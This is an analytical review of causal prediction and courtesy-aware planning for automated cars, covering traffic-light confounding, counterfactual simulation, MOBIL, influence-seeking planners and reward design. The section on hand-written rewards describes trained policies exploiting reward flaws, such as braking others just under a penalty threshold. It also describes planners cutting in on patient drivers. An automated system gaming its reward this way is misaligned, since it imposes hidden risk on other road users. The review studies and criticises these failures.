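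Across more than eight million pairs of vehicles, knowing A's path cut the average error in B's predicted position by 10%, from 3.49 m to 3.14 m. The error in the best of six forecasts fell by 3%, and by about 1% on Argoverse, a public benchmark. Most pairs of vehicles in a scene interact little, so small average gains are unsurprising.

Searching for high interactivity scores turned up some real interactions, such as a car yielding to another in a turn, but also two cars slowing down in parallel lanes because a traffic light had changed. Tolstaya and colleagues present the traffic light case as a failure and acknowledge that their model can't distinguish correlation from causation. They had checked the score by showing that knowing one car's path usually improved the forecast for the other more when the score was high. But a shared traffic light also raises the score and makes one car's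 path useful for forecasting the other's, so the check can't detect this error.

The network's inputs include information about traffic lights, but a light that is green at the moment of prediction may turn red three seconds later. If A's future path includes braking for that light, the network can infer the change from the path.

The team suggests first checking whether a proposed path for A is likely under the model. This would screen out bizarre plans, but not braking at a junction, which is ordinary.

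### One traffic light, two cars, 100 scenes

Suppose a log contains 100 scenes with the ego car and another car in parallel lanes. Both always brake when the light is red. Otherwise, each occasionally brakes for reasons unrelated to the other.

| Light | Scenes | Own car brakes | Other car brakes | Both brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Not red | 70 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 37 | 31 |

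The other car brakes in 31 of the 40 scenes where the ego car brakes (78%) and in 6 of the 60 where it doesn't (10%). A conditional predictor that isn't given the state of the light would learn these two rates. They are correct as forecasts, since anyone who sees the ego car brake should expect the other car to brake too.

Now suppose the automated car's software makes it brake in all 100 scenes, whatever the light. The light is still red in 30 of them, and the other car brakes in all 30. In the remaining 70, the other car brakes a tenth of the time, as before. It therefore brakes in 30 + 7 = 37 scenes, the same number as when nobody interfered, so forcing the automated car to brake has no effect on the other car.

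Both calculations use the same rates of braking, 100% on red and 10% otherwise, but weight them differently:

seeing the own car brake: 100% × 30/40 + 10% × 10/40 = 78%

making the own car brake: 100% × 30/100 + 10% × 70/100 = 37%

Seeing the own car brake is evidence that the light is red, so red-light scenes get three quarters of the weight instead of their ordinary 30%. Their share stays at 30% if the car is made to brake, because that is no evidence about the light. The mutual information between the two cars' braking is about 0.25 in natural-log units, where zero means unrelated. Among scenes with the same light, it is exactly zero.

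A planner that used the 78% figure would treat its own car as the cause of the neighbour's stop at the light. It might also brake to make the neighbour drop back and leave room, which wouldn't work.

### Stopping the forecast from looking ahead

Conditional predictions can also mislead when there is no traffic light. In the simulation by Tang and colleagues, for example, the forecast shows the human driver slowing too early. To remove this error from a real predictor, they modified Trajectron++, a network that can take the automated car's planned path as an input, and tested it on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving.

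Trajectron++ uses the automated car's planned path in three places. One part of the network receives the path step by step while generating the forecast, so each predicted movement depends only on what the automated car has done by then. Another part uses it only in training. The third causes the problem because it compresses the whole six-second plan into a summary, which the network uses to select what kind of future to predict. A lane change planned for the fifth second can therefore alter the other driver's predicted behavior in the first. Tang and colleagues disconnected this third input and changed nothing else.

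To measure how much a network looks ahead, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Here the players are pieces of the own car's path, and the gain is the reduction in error when predicting the other car's position. Suppose the error is 1.00 m with no information about the path, 0.96 m with its early part, 0.98 m with its late part and 0.95 m with both. The early part reduces the error by 4 cm if added first and 3 cm if added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5 cm. The late part reduces it by 2 cm if added first and 1 cm if added second, so its value is 1.5 cm. The two values add up to the total reduction of 5 cm.

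Tang and colleagues divided the six seconds into three equal segments and calculated how much each helped predict the *first* two seconds of the other vehicle's movement. The table shows how much each segment reduced the position error at two seconds.

| Part of the own car's path | 0–2 s | 2–4 s | 4–6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 3.3 cm | 1.2 cm | 1.1 cm |
| Summary disconnected | 1.6 cm | 0.0 cm | 0.0 cm |

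In the original network, about 40% of the improvement came from movements the ego car hadn't yet made. The amounts are tiny because they are averages over all scenes, and the ego car matters in few of them.

Disconnecting the summary left the average error of the closest of six forecasts unchanged at 1.61 m, compared with 1.73 m for a version that was not given the own car's path. But on a measure of the probability that the forecasts assigned to the true path, the original network improved on that version by 13% and the corrected network by only 5%. Ranking models by this measure would put the faulty network above the corrected one. Tang and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks admit only models whose later segments have Shapley values close to zero.

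A network could plausibly pass that test by ignoring its own car altogether. *Designing Explainable Autonomous Driving System for Trustworthy Interaction* (Tang, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, also studied a common type of predictor on motorway merges. The predictor's accuracy dropped sharply without the map, which suggests that it was relying on the road layout and making poor use of the surrounding traffic. A useful test should therefore also require the first segment to affect the network's output.

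The test can't detect a shared traffic light either. Suppose the light changes, the own car starts to brake one second later and the neighbour two seconds later. A model can predict the neighbour's braking from the own car's without using any later motion, so the later segments would have Shapley values of zero. But the model would still wrongly predict that braking on green makes the neighbour brake. The causal diagram in Tang and colleagues' paper includes only the two cars, not the light.

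Drivers act partly on what they expect others to do, and *Prediction by Anticipation* (Banijamali, Rohani and colleagues, 2021) models vehicle motion this way. A driver who sees another car's indicator may ease off two seconds before that car crosses the line. If the recording doesn't include indicators, the later lane change will seem to have influenced the driver's earlier movement. Recording the indicator and making it part of the plan solves this, because the planner can then predict what happens if the car signals now and moves over in two seconds.

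### Deleting a road user

Another way to look for causes is to delete a vehicle or pedestrian from a recorded scene and see whether the prediction changes. *DROID* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2021) uses this to work out what made a driver stop. Its network takes nearly seven seconds of video from a car's front camera and predicts whether the driver will stop or go. If it predicts "stop", the method blanks out each road user in turn and runs the network again. The one whose removal most increases the predicted probability of "go" counts as the cause.

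The network learned from about 846,000 frames of a Honda dataset. The training labels included what the driver did but not why. Li and colleagues created extra examples by deleting a random road user from scenes where the driver kept going, assuming the driver would still have kept going. This raised the network's average precision in predicting the driver's response from 83% to 95%.

They didn't create such examples for scenes where the driver stopped, for a reason that applies to every method of this kind. When a driver in congestion stops behind another car at a red light, human annotators label the car in front as the cause, but the driver would have stopped without it. This is the but-for problem again, and the method handles it badly because it always selects the object whose deletion changes the prediction most, even if no deletion changes it much. It also assumes that the cause is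 a vehicle or a pedestrian, so it can never select the light.

In the 630 test frames, drivers responded to crossing vehicles (311), parked vehicles (136), congestion (99) or crossing pedestrians (84). For a crossing vehicle, the annotators marked the closest vehicle as the cause. That is usually reasonable, but it means a method could score well by learning to pick whatever is nearest.

Tolstaya and colleagues compared their interactivity score with nearness as a way to choose which cars to keep when predicting the recording car's path. The scenes typically contained 10 to 32 cars, and they deleted all but a few. When they kept up to four, choosing the cars with the highest scores preserved the forecast better than choosing the nearest, but choosing the nearest worked better when they kept more.

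In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people label which road users in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset had influenced the driver of the recording car, then deleted road users who hadn't. Deleting them shouldn't have changed the driver's behaviour, but the prediction errors of the tested models changed by 25% to 38%. Some of the models' dependence on these road users may be sensible. A car braking in the next lane doesn't influence the driver, but it can be good evidence of a red light that the model can't otherwise detect. This dependence would still mislead a planner that used the model to predict the effects of its own braking.

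Deleting a car from recorded traffic compares what happened with what would have happened if the car had been absent. This comparison is of little use to a planner choosing between moving over and staying in lane, because the car is on the road either way.

### Rerunning a recorded scene

Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, changed a driver's decision but left the car in the scene. They used highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorway traffic, and looked for moments when a driver settled on a new speed. A change counted as a decision if it lasted at least a second and was at least 1 m/s.

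To test whether one driver's decision caused another's, the method simulates the scene four times, with and without each of the two decisions. In the lane-change example, treat the own car's move as the possible cause and the other driver's slowing as the possible effect:

| | Driver behind slows | Driver behind holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Own car moves over | no collision | collision after 5 s |
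| Own car stays in lane | no collision | no collision |

The driver behind had to slow only because the ego car moved over, so the method infers a causal link. This is close to the test that a driver is forced to brake if *not* braking would have led to a collision. Under that test, two cars braking in parallel lanes are also correctly treated as unrelated, because neither would have hit the other if it hadn't braked.

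Howard and Kunze tested the method on 3,396 scenes, each with one car following another and a third in a different lane. They assumed that the leading car influenced the one behind it and that the third car had no connection with either. Three cars allow six links, of which one is correct, so deciding each link by a coin toss would give an F1 score of about 0.25. The collision test scored 0.65, about 0.2 more than the best existing method, which looked for statistical patterns in the movements. A version that judged outcomes by a mixture of speed, time to collision and actual collisions scored 0.51, and combining the two tests gave 0.64.

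These scores depend on the assumption about which links are real. If two cars in a lane slow for a queue, the one behind might have slowed just as much without the one in front. The simulation could easily fail to show this. When it removes the leader's braking, the leader drives on and the follower no longer needs to brake to avoid it, so the method attributes the follower's braking to the leader. To avoid this error, the simulation would also have to include the queue and the follower's reaction to it.

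The collision test also misses polite reactions. A driver who eases off for a signalling car that would otherwise have waited was in no danger of a collision. The test also misses braking to keep a comfortable gap. Howard and Kunze hoped the version with several factors would detect more subtle motives, and they suggested learning from data what drivers care about.

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) use simulation to explain an automated car's own decisions. Their method, CEMA, returns to a moment before the decision, simulates many ways the traffic could have developed, and finds which features of those simulations correlate with the decision. In simulated driving scenes, it identified the correct causes even with many other vehicles present, and study participants rated its explanations about as highly as good ones written by people. CEMA has only a model of the human driver behind, so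 any error in how that model reacts will carry over into the explanation.

### Learning a causal diagram from data

The methods described so far change one thing in a particular scene. In *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving*, Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead tried to learn a general causal diagram of why drivers change lanes. They used 600,000 samples from highD and converted speeds, gaps and other measurements into 47 variables with values such as "close" or "much faster". Experts ruled out arrows that made no sense, such as a future lane change affecting present traffic, and an algorithm chose among the remaining arrows.

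The resulting model predicted lane changes with an F1 score above 95% during the last three seconds before the car reached the lane marking, and 81% between four and five seconds before. Under the learned diagram, changing the time to collision with the car ahead from "diverging fast" to "critical" raised the probability of a lane change by 45 percentage points. Starting to drift to the right raised it by 50 points, but the drift is hardly a cause, since a car drifting to the right is usually already changing lanes. When Manzour and colleagues moved the reference point to before the sideways movement began, the effect of the drift fell to between 7 and 9 points.

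They then tried to refute their estimates in three ways. Replacing the supposed cause with a random variable reduced the effects to nearly zero, as it should. Adding a random variable as an extra common cause changed little, and so did using only 80% of the data. They say that passing these tests doesn't prove real-world causality. In the traffic-light example, the true effect is zero, but without information about the light, the own car's braking appears to raise the probability that the other car brakes by 78 − 10 = 68 points. This estimate would still pass all three tests. A random substitute for the own car's braking would have almost no effect, and the estimate would stay at about 68 points after adding a random common cause or dropping a fifth of the scenes.

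The study also examines what makes a driver change lanes, while the rule against forcing others to brake concerns how the lane change affects the driver behind. The same approach could address that effect if it used braking by the driver behind as the outcome. But it would need data on the common causes of the lane change and the braking, and a drone recording may not contain them all.

### When a log can identify an effect

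Recorded traffic can reveal the effect of a manoeuvre if the log contains every common cause of the manoeuvre and the other driver's reaction, and if each manoeuvre under consideration has some chance of occurring in every situation the log covers. *Space as an Interventional Invariant* (2026), a paper about spatial models of cities, gives both conditions in general form.

In the traffic-light example, recording the light satisfies the first condition. One can then calculate the braking rate separately for red lights and for other lights, and average the two rates, weighted by how often each kind of light occurs, as in the calculation that gave 37%.

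The second condition fails because the log has no scene in which the own car keeps going on red. The log can therefore show how often the other car would brake if the own car always braked, but not if it never did. The other car brakes in 7 scenes where the light isn't red. In the 30 scenes where it is red, the other car might brake in all or none of them if the own car kept going. So if the own car never braked, the other would brake in between 7% and 37% of scenes, and more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range. We know the answer is close to 37% because most drivers stop at a red light whatever the car beside them does, but we can't learn that from the log.

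Factors that can affect both a lane change and the other driver's reaction include the initial gap, both cars' speeds, the traffic ahead, and anything the other driver did before the car changing lanes committed to the move, such as easing off the accelerator.

An analysis should not hold every recorded variable constant. Manzour and colleagues distinguish common causes from mediators, which transmit an effect. The gap before the lane change is a common cause, while the gap just after it is a mediator, because moving over shortens the gap and the short gap makes the driver behind brake. Comparing only scenes with the same gap afterwards would remove much of the effect the analysis is meant to measure.

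Some shared causes will never appear in the data. Two drivers might notice brake lights half a kilometre ahead, beyond the range of the recording car's sensors. Analysts can estimate how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a result, but they can't rule it out from the log alone.

### Why rude manoeuvres are the hardest to learn about

The second condition is hardest to meet for the manoeuvres the rule is meant to prevent, because most people avoid them. Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 moments at which another car is about 30 m behind in the next lane and closing at 6 m/s, and that one driver in a thousand changes lanes anyway. That gives 100 lane changes. If the driver behind had already begun to slow in 80 of them, only 20 show what happens when that driver has not made room. If the driver behind braked hard in 4 of those 20, the estimated rate is 20%, but the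 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. Dividing the 20 cases further by weather or vehicle type would leave very few in each group.

Those 20 cases may also be unrepresentative. A driver who pulls out in front of a much faster car may have a powerful engine and accelerate hard, or may not have looked. An automated car that copied the same path up to the lane marking might behave quite differently afterwards.

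A neural network will make a prediction even for a manoeuvre that was almost absent from its training data, and the prediction may look as precise as any other. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend adding a detector for plans unlike any in that data, so that the planner can't exploit prediction errors on them. Tolstaya and colleagues' check for unlikely paths could serve the same purpose. Rejecting every unfamiliar plan would tend to make the car more polite, since rude lane changes are rare, but it could also rule out unusually considerate plans, such as slowing early to let a line of cars pass.

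Pooling more recordings helps if drivers somewhere make such lane changes, for example in a city where people accept smaller gaps. But drivers there will expect others to cut in and may brake earlier. Using their reactions to predict those of drivers elsewhere requires the further assumption that both groups react alike, which can't be checked with the extra data.

### What experiments could add

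In a randomised experiment, chance decides what the own car does, so no traffic light or hidden queue can influence the choice. Both conditions hold by design, at least for the actions the experiment includes. Howard and Kunze rule out experiments on public roads as unsafe. They are plainly right about close cut-ins, since no operator should cut in on people at random to see how hard they brake.

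In a milder comparison, an automated car making a lane change that is acceptable anyway could choose at random between indicating for two seconds and for four, and record how the driver behind responds. If 12% of drivers brake after the shorter signal and 10% after the longer one, detecting the difference reliably would take about 3,800 lane changes with each signal. That is a lot for a research team with one car but not for a large fleet. The results would apply to ordinary lane changes, and extending them to a 30 m gap would again require a model.

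A natural experiment relies on something that influences a car's choice but has no other connection with the driver behind. A passenger's destination might work, because of two cars travelling in the same lane at the same speed, one may have to move over for the next exit. Suppose 60% of the cars bound for the exit change lanes on a certain stretch, compared with 20% of the others, and that drivers behind in the next lane brake in 16% of the exit-bound journeys and 12% of the others. That is 40 extra lane changes and 4 extra cases of braking per 100 journeys, so each extra lane change raised the chance of braking by about 10 percentage points on average.

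That calculation fails if the destination affects the driver behind in any way except through the lane change. For example, a car approaching its exit may slow down, and the driver behind may brake for that. The estimate also covers only lane changes made because of the exit. It leaves out drivers who would have changed lanes wherever they were going, and who may well leave the smallest gaps.

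## Planners that count the cost to other drivers, tested in simulation

In a simulator, researchers can have an automated car cut in front of another driver as often as they like, then rerun the same few seconds with the car staying in its lane to get a counterfactual baseline. But the other driver is simulated too, so the comparison depends on how its programmers decided it should react.

A planner that takes other drivers into account can work in a loop. In the lane-change example, it proposes a movement, such as moving over now, and predicts how the driver behind will respond if the car does so. It estimates what that driver would have done under the baseline and subtracts one cost from the other. It then multiplies the difference by a weight and adds it to the car's own cost in time, comfort and risk:

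total cost = own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost with this plan − driver's cost in the baseline)

The part after λ is the courtesy term, and λ is the courtesy weight. The planner compares this total across many possible movements and picks the movement with the lowest. It carries out only the first fraction of a second of that plan, then replans from new sensor readings. Engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning lets the car turn back if the driver behind doesn't slow as predicted, but only while there is still room.

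### MOBIL and the politeness factor

MOBIL, short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes", is a simpler model that compares accelerations at a single instant. Its creators wanted simulated drivers to change lanes realistically. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) describes its two conditions. The first is a constraint: the new follower, meaning the driver behind in the target lane, must not have to brake harder than about 4 m/s². That is looser than the 3.0 m/s² in Regulation 157. The second applies to lane changes the driver wants but doesn't need:

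own gain > p × (new follower's loss − old follower's gain) + threshold

Gains and losses are changes in acceleration, and p is the politeness factor. At p = 0 the driver considers only their own gain, and at p = 1 the driver weighs everyone's gains and losses equally. p is typically between 0 and 0.5. A threshold of about 0.2 m/s² prevents lane changes for trivial gains.

Suppose a car stuck behind a lorry would gain 1.0 m/s² by changing lanes. Its new follower would lose 2.0 m/s² and its old follower would gain 0.3 m/s². The car changes lanes if 1.0 is greater than 1.7p + 0.2, so it stays in its lane when p is above about 0.47.

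MOBIL compares changing lanes with staying in lane. If the new follower is already braking at 2 m/s² for a queue and the lane change would raise this to 3 m/s², MOBIL counts only the extra 1 m/s². Unlike the harm formula of Richens and colleagues, MOBIL lets one driver's gain cancel another's loss. The second condition covers only optional lane changes, so a driver whose lane is ending can make others brake at up to 4 m/s², however high p is.

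The accelerations come from a separate model of how drivers follow the car ahead, often the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM):

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the speed they want, s the gap, Δv the closing speed and s* the gap they want. For a "normal" driver, *Agents for Traffic Simulation* sets v₀ to 120 km/h, the time gap T to 1.5 seconds, the standstill gap s₀ to 2 m, the maximum acceleration a to 1.4 m/s² and the comfortable braking b to 2.0 m/s².

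With these values, the driver 30 m behind at 31 m/s would want a gap of 104 m and would brake at 16.5 m/s², nearly twice what a car can manage. MOBIL would therefore reject the lane change until the gap reached 59 m, or 43 m with the settings for an "aggressive" driver. But a driver content to follow 10 m behind needs to brake at only 1.3 m/s². The same lane change is therefore unacceptable in one simulation and mild in another, even before anyone chooses a politeness factor.

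MOBIL also counts only the effects on the nearest drivers. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* describes a simulated ring road with dense traffic, where one lane change makes the next driver brake and the slowing grows from car to car until some stop completely. On real motorways, such stop-and-go waves can travel backwards for more than 10 km. For the driver who started the wave, the politeness factor would count only the first car's braking.

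### Planning to make people slow down

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, wanted to cure automated cars of excessive caution. Their planner solves one optimisation problem inside another:

driver's response to plan u = the movement h that maximises R_driver(u, h)

car's plan = the u that maximises R_car(u, driver's response to u)

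The driver's reward, R_driver, was learned from examples of human driving. The car plans as the leader in a Stackelberg game, so it assumes the driver will adapt to whatever it does. It uses R_driver only to predict what the driver will do. If the car's own reward, R_car, has no term for the driver's discomfort, making the driver brake hard does not lower the car's reward, provided the driver can be relied on to brake.

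The planner found manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. It merged in front of a human driver to slow them down, and blocked two lanes to move them into a third. At a four-way stop, it backed up slightly so that the human would go first. Sadigh and colleagues contrast the merge with that of a planner that treated the human as a moving obstacle. That planner waited and merged behind the human.

In a user study, people drove the human car, and the results suggested that the automated car could influence their driving as intended. This is better evidence that the predicted influence is real than a test with a simulated driver could provide, but it doesn't establish whether the people minded.

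*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) presents a later version that also estimates the other driver's style during the encounter. The car probes for it, for example by inching forward at a junction to find out whether it can go. Probing improved efficiency over passive observation, but it could itself make somebody brake. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this work, describes the car's actions as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". The method can also produce polite behaviour, as when the car reversed at the four-way stop, depending on what the designer puts in R_car.

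### Adding a courtesy term

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* keeps the two-part optimisation and adds the courtesy term from the formula above. The driver's cost covers speed, comfort, safety and progress towards a goal. The effect of λ is easier to follow if the cost is only the square of the driver's braking.

Suppose merging now makes the other driver brake at 2 m/s², a penalty of 4 for that driver, while waiting carries a penalty of 3 for the automated car and none for the driver. If λ is the weight on the driver's penalty, merging totals 4λ and waiting totals 3, so the car waits when λ exceeds 0.75.

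Squaring the braking also makes the decision depend on uncertainty about how hard the other driver will brake. If half of drivers would brake at 0.5 m/s² and half at 3.5 m/s², the average braking is still 2 m/s², but the average squared braking is 6.25. The car should then wait once λ exceeds 0.48, so a planner that predicts only the average driver will cut in too often.

Suppose a queue ahead would have made the driver brake at 2 m/s² anyway. The true courtesy cost is zero, so the car should merge whatever the value of λ. A planner that attributes all the braking behind the car to the merge, and none to waiting, will instead wait when λ is above 0.75. Waiting loses the car 3 points, and the driver brakes just as hard.

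The planner can avoid this by subtracting the baseline or by counting the braking against both options. The second method makes the totals 4λ for merging and 3 + 4λ for waiting, so merging is again the better option. Either way, the planner has to predict that the driver will also brake if the car waits, and a confounder may make that prediction wrong.

Subtracting a fixed baseline can't change which plan is best unless the "max" takes effect, as it does in one of the simulations in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*. A human driver is about to turn right into the path of the automated car, which is going straight on. If the baseline is the automated car keeping its speed, the driver has to slow down in the baseline too, so the car adds no courtesy cost by going first. Yielding would leave the driver better off than in the baseline, but the "max" keeps the courtesy cost from falling below zero,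 so the car goes first. It yields if the baseline is that the car is absent, or that it does whatever suits the human best.

The other simulations gave more intuitive results. In a lane change that both cars began at 0.9 m/s, the selfish car accelerated and cut in, while the courteous car slowed and merged behind. When turning left across the human's path, the selfish car went immediately and the courteous car waited in the middle of the junction.

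In the most unusual case, the automated car's lane was blocked and it had to use the oncoming lane. With a high λ, it first reversed to block a third car from pulling out, so that the oncoming human driver could pass undisturbed. The planner accounted for courtesy only to the human driver and had no penalty for obstructing the third car. The paper acknowledges that this behavior may not be practical on real roads.

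These simulations used a one-tenth scale model of a road, and the planner looked ahead one second, in ten steps of 0.1 seconds. In the running example, a driver with a one-second reaction time would not yet have braked when such a forecast ended. The method could use a longer horizon.

The paper also compared the planner's lane changes with 53 that people made on a Californian motorway. The planner used weights learned from 100 other lane changes recorded there. Adding the courtesy term brought the planned paths closer to the human ones and left more room for the driver behind. According to the paper, λ is difficult to set. Learning it from human drivers, as in this test, reproduces how people drive now, which may not be what a designer wants.

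### Counting every change as a disturbance

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, define courtesy as leaving the other driver's plans undisturbed. Their planner computes how likely each possible movement of the other car is, once with the automated car present and once without it. It then measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

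D = sum over movements of P(without) × log [P(without) / P(with)]

courtesy reward = e^(−D)

The reward is 1 if the automated car changes nothing, and falls towards 0 as the two sets of probabilities differ more. In the invented example below, the driver behind would probably keep a steady speed if the automated car were absent.

| | Driver brakes | Driver holds speed | D | Courtesy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
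| Automated car absent | 10% | 90% | | |
| Moves over now | 70% | 30% | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Moves over later | 20% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.96 |

An advantage of this measure is that it uses the whole forecast, so a plan loses reward even if it only makes braking more likely. But the measure ignores how unpleasant a reaction is. If a driver who would certainly have held speed now has a 10% chance of doing something else, D is 0.11, whether the driver lifts off the accelerator or makes an emergency stop. The measure also doesn't distinguish help from hindrance. If the automated car's presence cut the chance of braking from 90% to 30%, D would be 0.79, the same as for the rude lane change in the table.

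Wang and colleagues tested three policies in a simulated American roundabout, using starting positions and speeds recorded in real traffic. The automated car was entering while another car was already going round. One policy was designed only for the automated car's own progress, comfort and safety, and another only for courtesy. The third was designed for "confidence", meaning it gave priority to movements that made the other driver's response easy to predict.

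| Policy | Average distance between cars | Average interaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 8.74 m | 4.63 s |
| Courteous | 10.26 m | 4.38 s |
| Confidence-seeking | 5.74 m | 5.24 s |

When the courteous car was clearly ahead, it sped up to leave the other car more room. Otherwise, it braked to let the other car pass. The confidence-seeking car slowed down to block the other car when ahead and chased it when behind, because both made the other driver's next move more certain. Rewarding predictability may therefore lead a car to block or chase other drivers.

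Wang and colleagues conclude that courtesy is both safer and more efficient. The efficiency result is weaker than it looks, because they measured the time only until *either* car passed the crossing point. If the automated car brakes and lets the other one through, the recorded time is short, however long the automated car then waits. The simulation also gave the other car the automated car's exact plan, which rules out the misunderstandings that make real roundabouts slow.

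In *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic*, Ozkan and Ma (2021) use a courtesy term with no baseline. Their automated car follows one vehicle and leads another with a simulated human driver. The courtesy term is the squared difference between the speed limit and that driver's speed, weighted by social value orientation. The car is therefore penalized whenever the driver behind is below the limit, whatever the reason.

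Squaring the driver's shortfall from the speed limit has an odd effect in a traffic jam. With a limit of 25 m/s, slowing the driver from 25 to 24 m/s adds 1 point to the penalty, while slowing them from 10 to 9 m/s adds 31. The car therefore has the strongest incentive to close up on the vehicle ahead when a jam it didn't cause has already slowed everyone. Ozkan and Ma report that the altruistic car disturbed the following driver less, and that this driver kept a considerably smaller gap. They count the smaller gap as a benefit because more traffic fits on the road, but it also leaves less room to brake.

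### Hand-written rewards

Reinforcement learning does most of the optimisation before the vehicle drives on the road. A policy drives in a simulator, receives a reward after each step and gradually shifts towards actions that led to higher rewards. Once trained, it can react without comparing plans each time. The designer still has to write the reward, and training will favour behaviour that exploits any mistakes in it.

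Suppose a reward function subtracts 1 point per second of delay and 100 points per collision. A policy trained on it will accept an increase of up to 1 percentage point in the chance of a collision to save one second. In the lane-change example, where waiting takes nearly seven seconds, it will accept an increase of almost 7 percentage points to avoid the wait. Penalties that look reasonable can therefore produce a risk that no designer would choose on purpose. Similarly, if the penalty for making other drivers brake starts at 2 m/s², a policy may learn to make them brake at 1.9 m/s².

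Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran eight sanity checks on rewards from published research and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check looks at how a reward ranks a crash, standing still and a successful trip. A designer can do this on paper before training.

The choice of simulated drivers matters as well as the reward. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained motorway policies among eight kinds of simulated driver. Three combined MOBIL with a car-following rule such as the IDM, three were neural networks trained on German motorway recordings, and two accelerated and steered at random. The researchers then tested every policy among all eight kinds, using versions fitted to separate recordings.

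When tested among IDM drivers, the policy trained with IDM drivers earned an average reward of 26.9, less than policies trained with either of the other rule-based drivers or with any of the neural networks. Policies trained with rule-based drivers generally did worse when tested among the neural networks, while those trained with the neural networks did fairly well among rule-based drivers.

The neural-network drivers had crash rates of 45% to 63%, compared with almost zero for the rule-based ones. The neural-network driver that crashed most came closest to the recordings in its overall mix of speeds, accelerations and gaps, so matching the recordings statistically doesn't guarantee plausible driving. Jiang and colleagues suspect that training with difficult drivers makes a policy more robust, although training with the random drivers, which crashed even more, worked poorly.

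One explanation is that a policy trained among drivers who always brake in time learns to rely on their braking. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because its reward covered the automated car's own speed and safety, and a policy could have earned a higher score by forcing more drivers to brake.

### Cutting in on patient drivers

A planner that predicts reactions well can identify which drivers will give way. Without a courtesy term that penalizes inconveniencing others, its objective favors cutting in on careful drivers rather than reckless ones. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* describes how planners that model people's reactions start to cut people off and inch forward at junctions to go first.

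A courtesy term reduces this but doesn't remove it if the planner measures cost by each driver's own preferences. Suppose braking at 2 m/s² costs an impatient driver 4 points and a patient one only 1. If λ = 1 and waiting costs the automated car 3 points, it waits for the impatient driver and cuts in on the patient one. Over thousands of journeys, the most patient drivers would do most of the braking. Assigning the same cost to the same braking for every driver would be fairer, even if it described individual drivers less accurately.

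### Freezing in dense traffic

A planner can also fail in the opposite way, by never moving the car. In *Unfreezing the robot*, a paper on robots moving through crowds, Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem. Suppose a planner rejects any movement with more than a 5% chance of a conflict, and each nearby driver independently adds a 3% chance. The planner accepts the movement with one driver nearby but rejects it with two, because the chance rises to 5.9%. With ten drivers it is 26%. If every possible movement exceeds the limit, the car stays where it is. Predicting that other drivers will react lowers these probabilities, which is why Trautman and Krause argued for modelling cooperation.

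A courtesy term can also freeze a car that predicts reactions perfectly. Suppose the automated car's lane is ending beside a steady stream of traffic, and merging into any gap would make another driver brake at 2 m/s². With λ = 1, merging adds a penalty of 4 and waiting for the next gap adds 3, so the car waits. The penalties are the same at the next gap, so it waits again. After ten gaps, it has accumulated a penalty of 30 to avoid a penalty of 4, and it still has to merge.

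The mistake is that the penalty for waiting leaves out the merge that has to follow. Waiting for one gap and then merging has a total penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, so a planner that looked that far ahead would merge at once. Lowering λ would also get the car moving, but the car would then cut in front of drivers even when there was a good gap just behind them.

### Drivers who take advantage

Other drivers can learn to exploit a car that reliably gives way. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* describes a mild version of this, in which the politeness factor, p, lets a "pushy" driver induce a slower one ahead to change lanes. If a car comes up fast behind and has to brake at 1.5 m/s², a slower driver with p = 0.5 will move into an empty lane even if that reduces their own acceleration by up to 0.55 m/s². Giving way like this is often courteous on a motorway, but at a merge it could let driver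 after driver push in front.

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) proposed that an automated car respond to bullying so that the bully gains nothing from it and the car loses as little as possible. The car chooses its response on the assumption that the other driver will then do whatever benefits them most. The researchers report that this discouraged people from bullying a virtual automated car.

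Suppose a driver gains 2 points by barging in when the automated car yields, and loses 6 when the car holds its ground. If the car holds its ground more than a quarter of the time, a driver who barges in loses points on average. The car can still yield in most encounters, because the risk that it won't is enough to deter drivers from barging in.

An automated car that refuses to give way makes another driver brake, which is what the rule forbids. Refusing is easier to defend when the automated car has priority and the other driver has ample room to stop. It also works only if drivers recognise automated cars and expect to meet them again; it will just frighten a driver who has never encountered one.

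### Results that depend on the simulated driver

In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, the planner predicts the simulated driver's behavior using the same cost function that driver follows, so its predictions are correct by construction. The simulations confirm that a courtesy term has the effect its formula suggests. Whether it would help a real driver depends on how closely that driver resembles the model.

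A small difference in the other driver's reaction time can reverse the planner's decision. In the running example, a driver who reacts after one second and wants to keep a 10 m gap has to brake at 1.3 m/s², for a squared cost of about 1.7. If the driver takes two seconds to react, the braking rises to 2.25 m/s² and the cost to 5.1. With λ = 1 and a waiting cost of 3, a planner that assumes a one-second reaction will cut in front of the slower driver when it should have waited.

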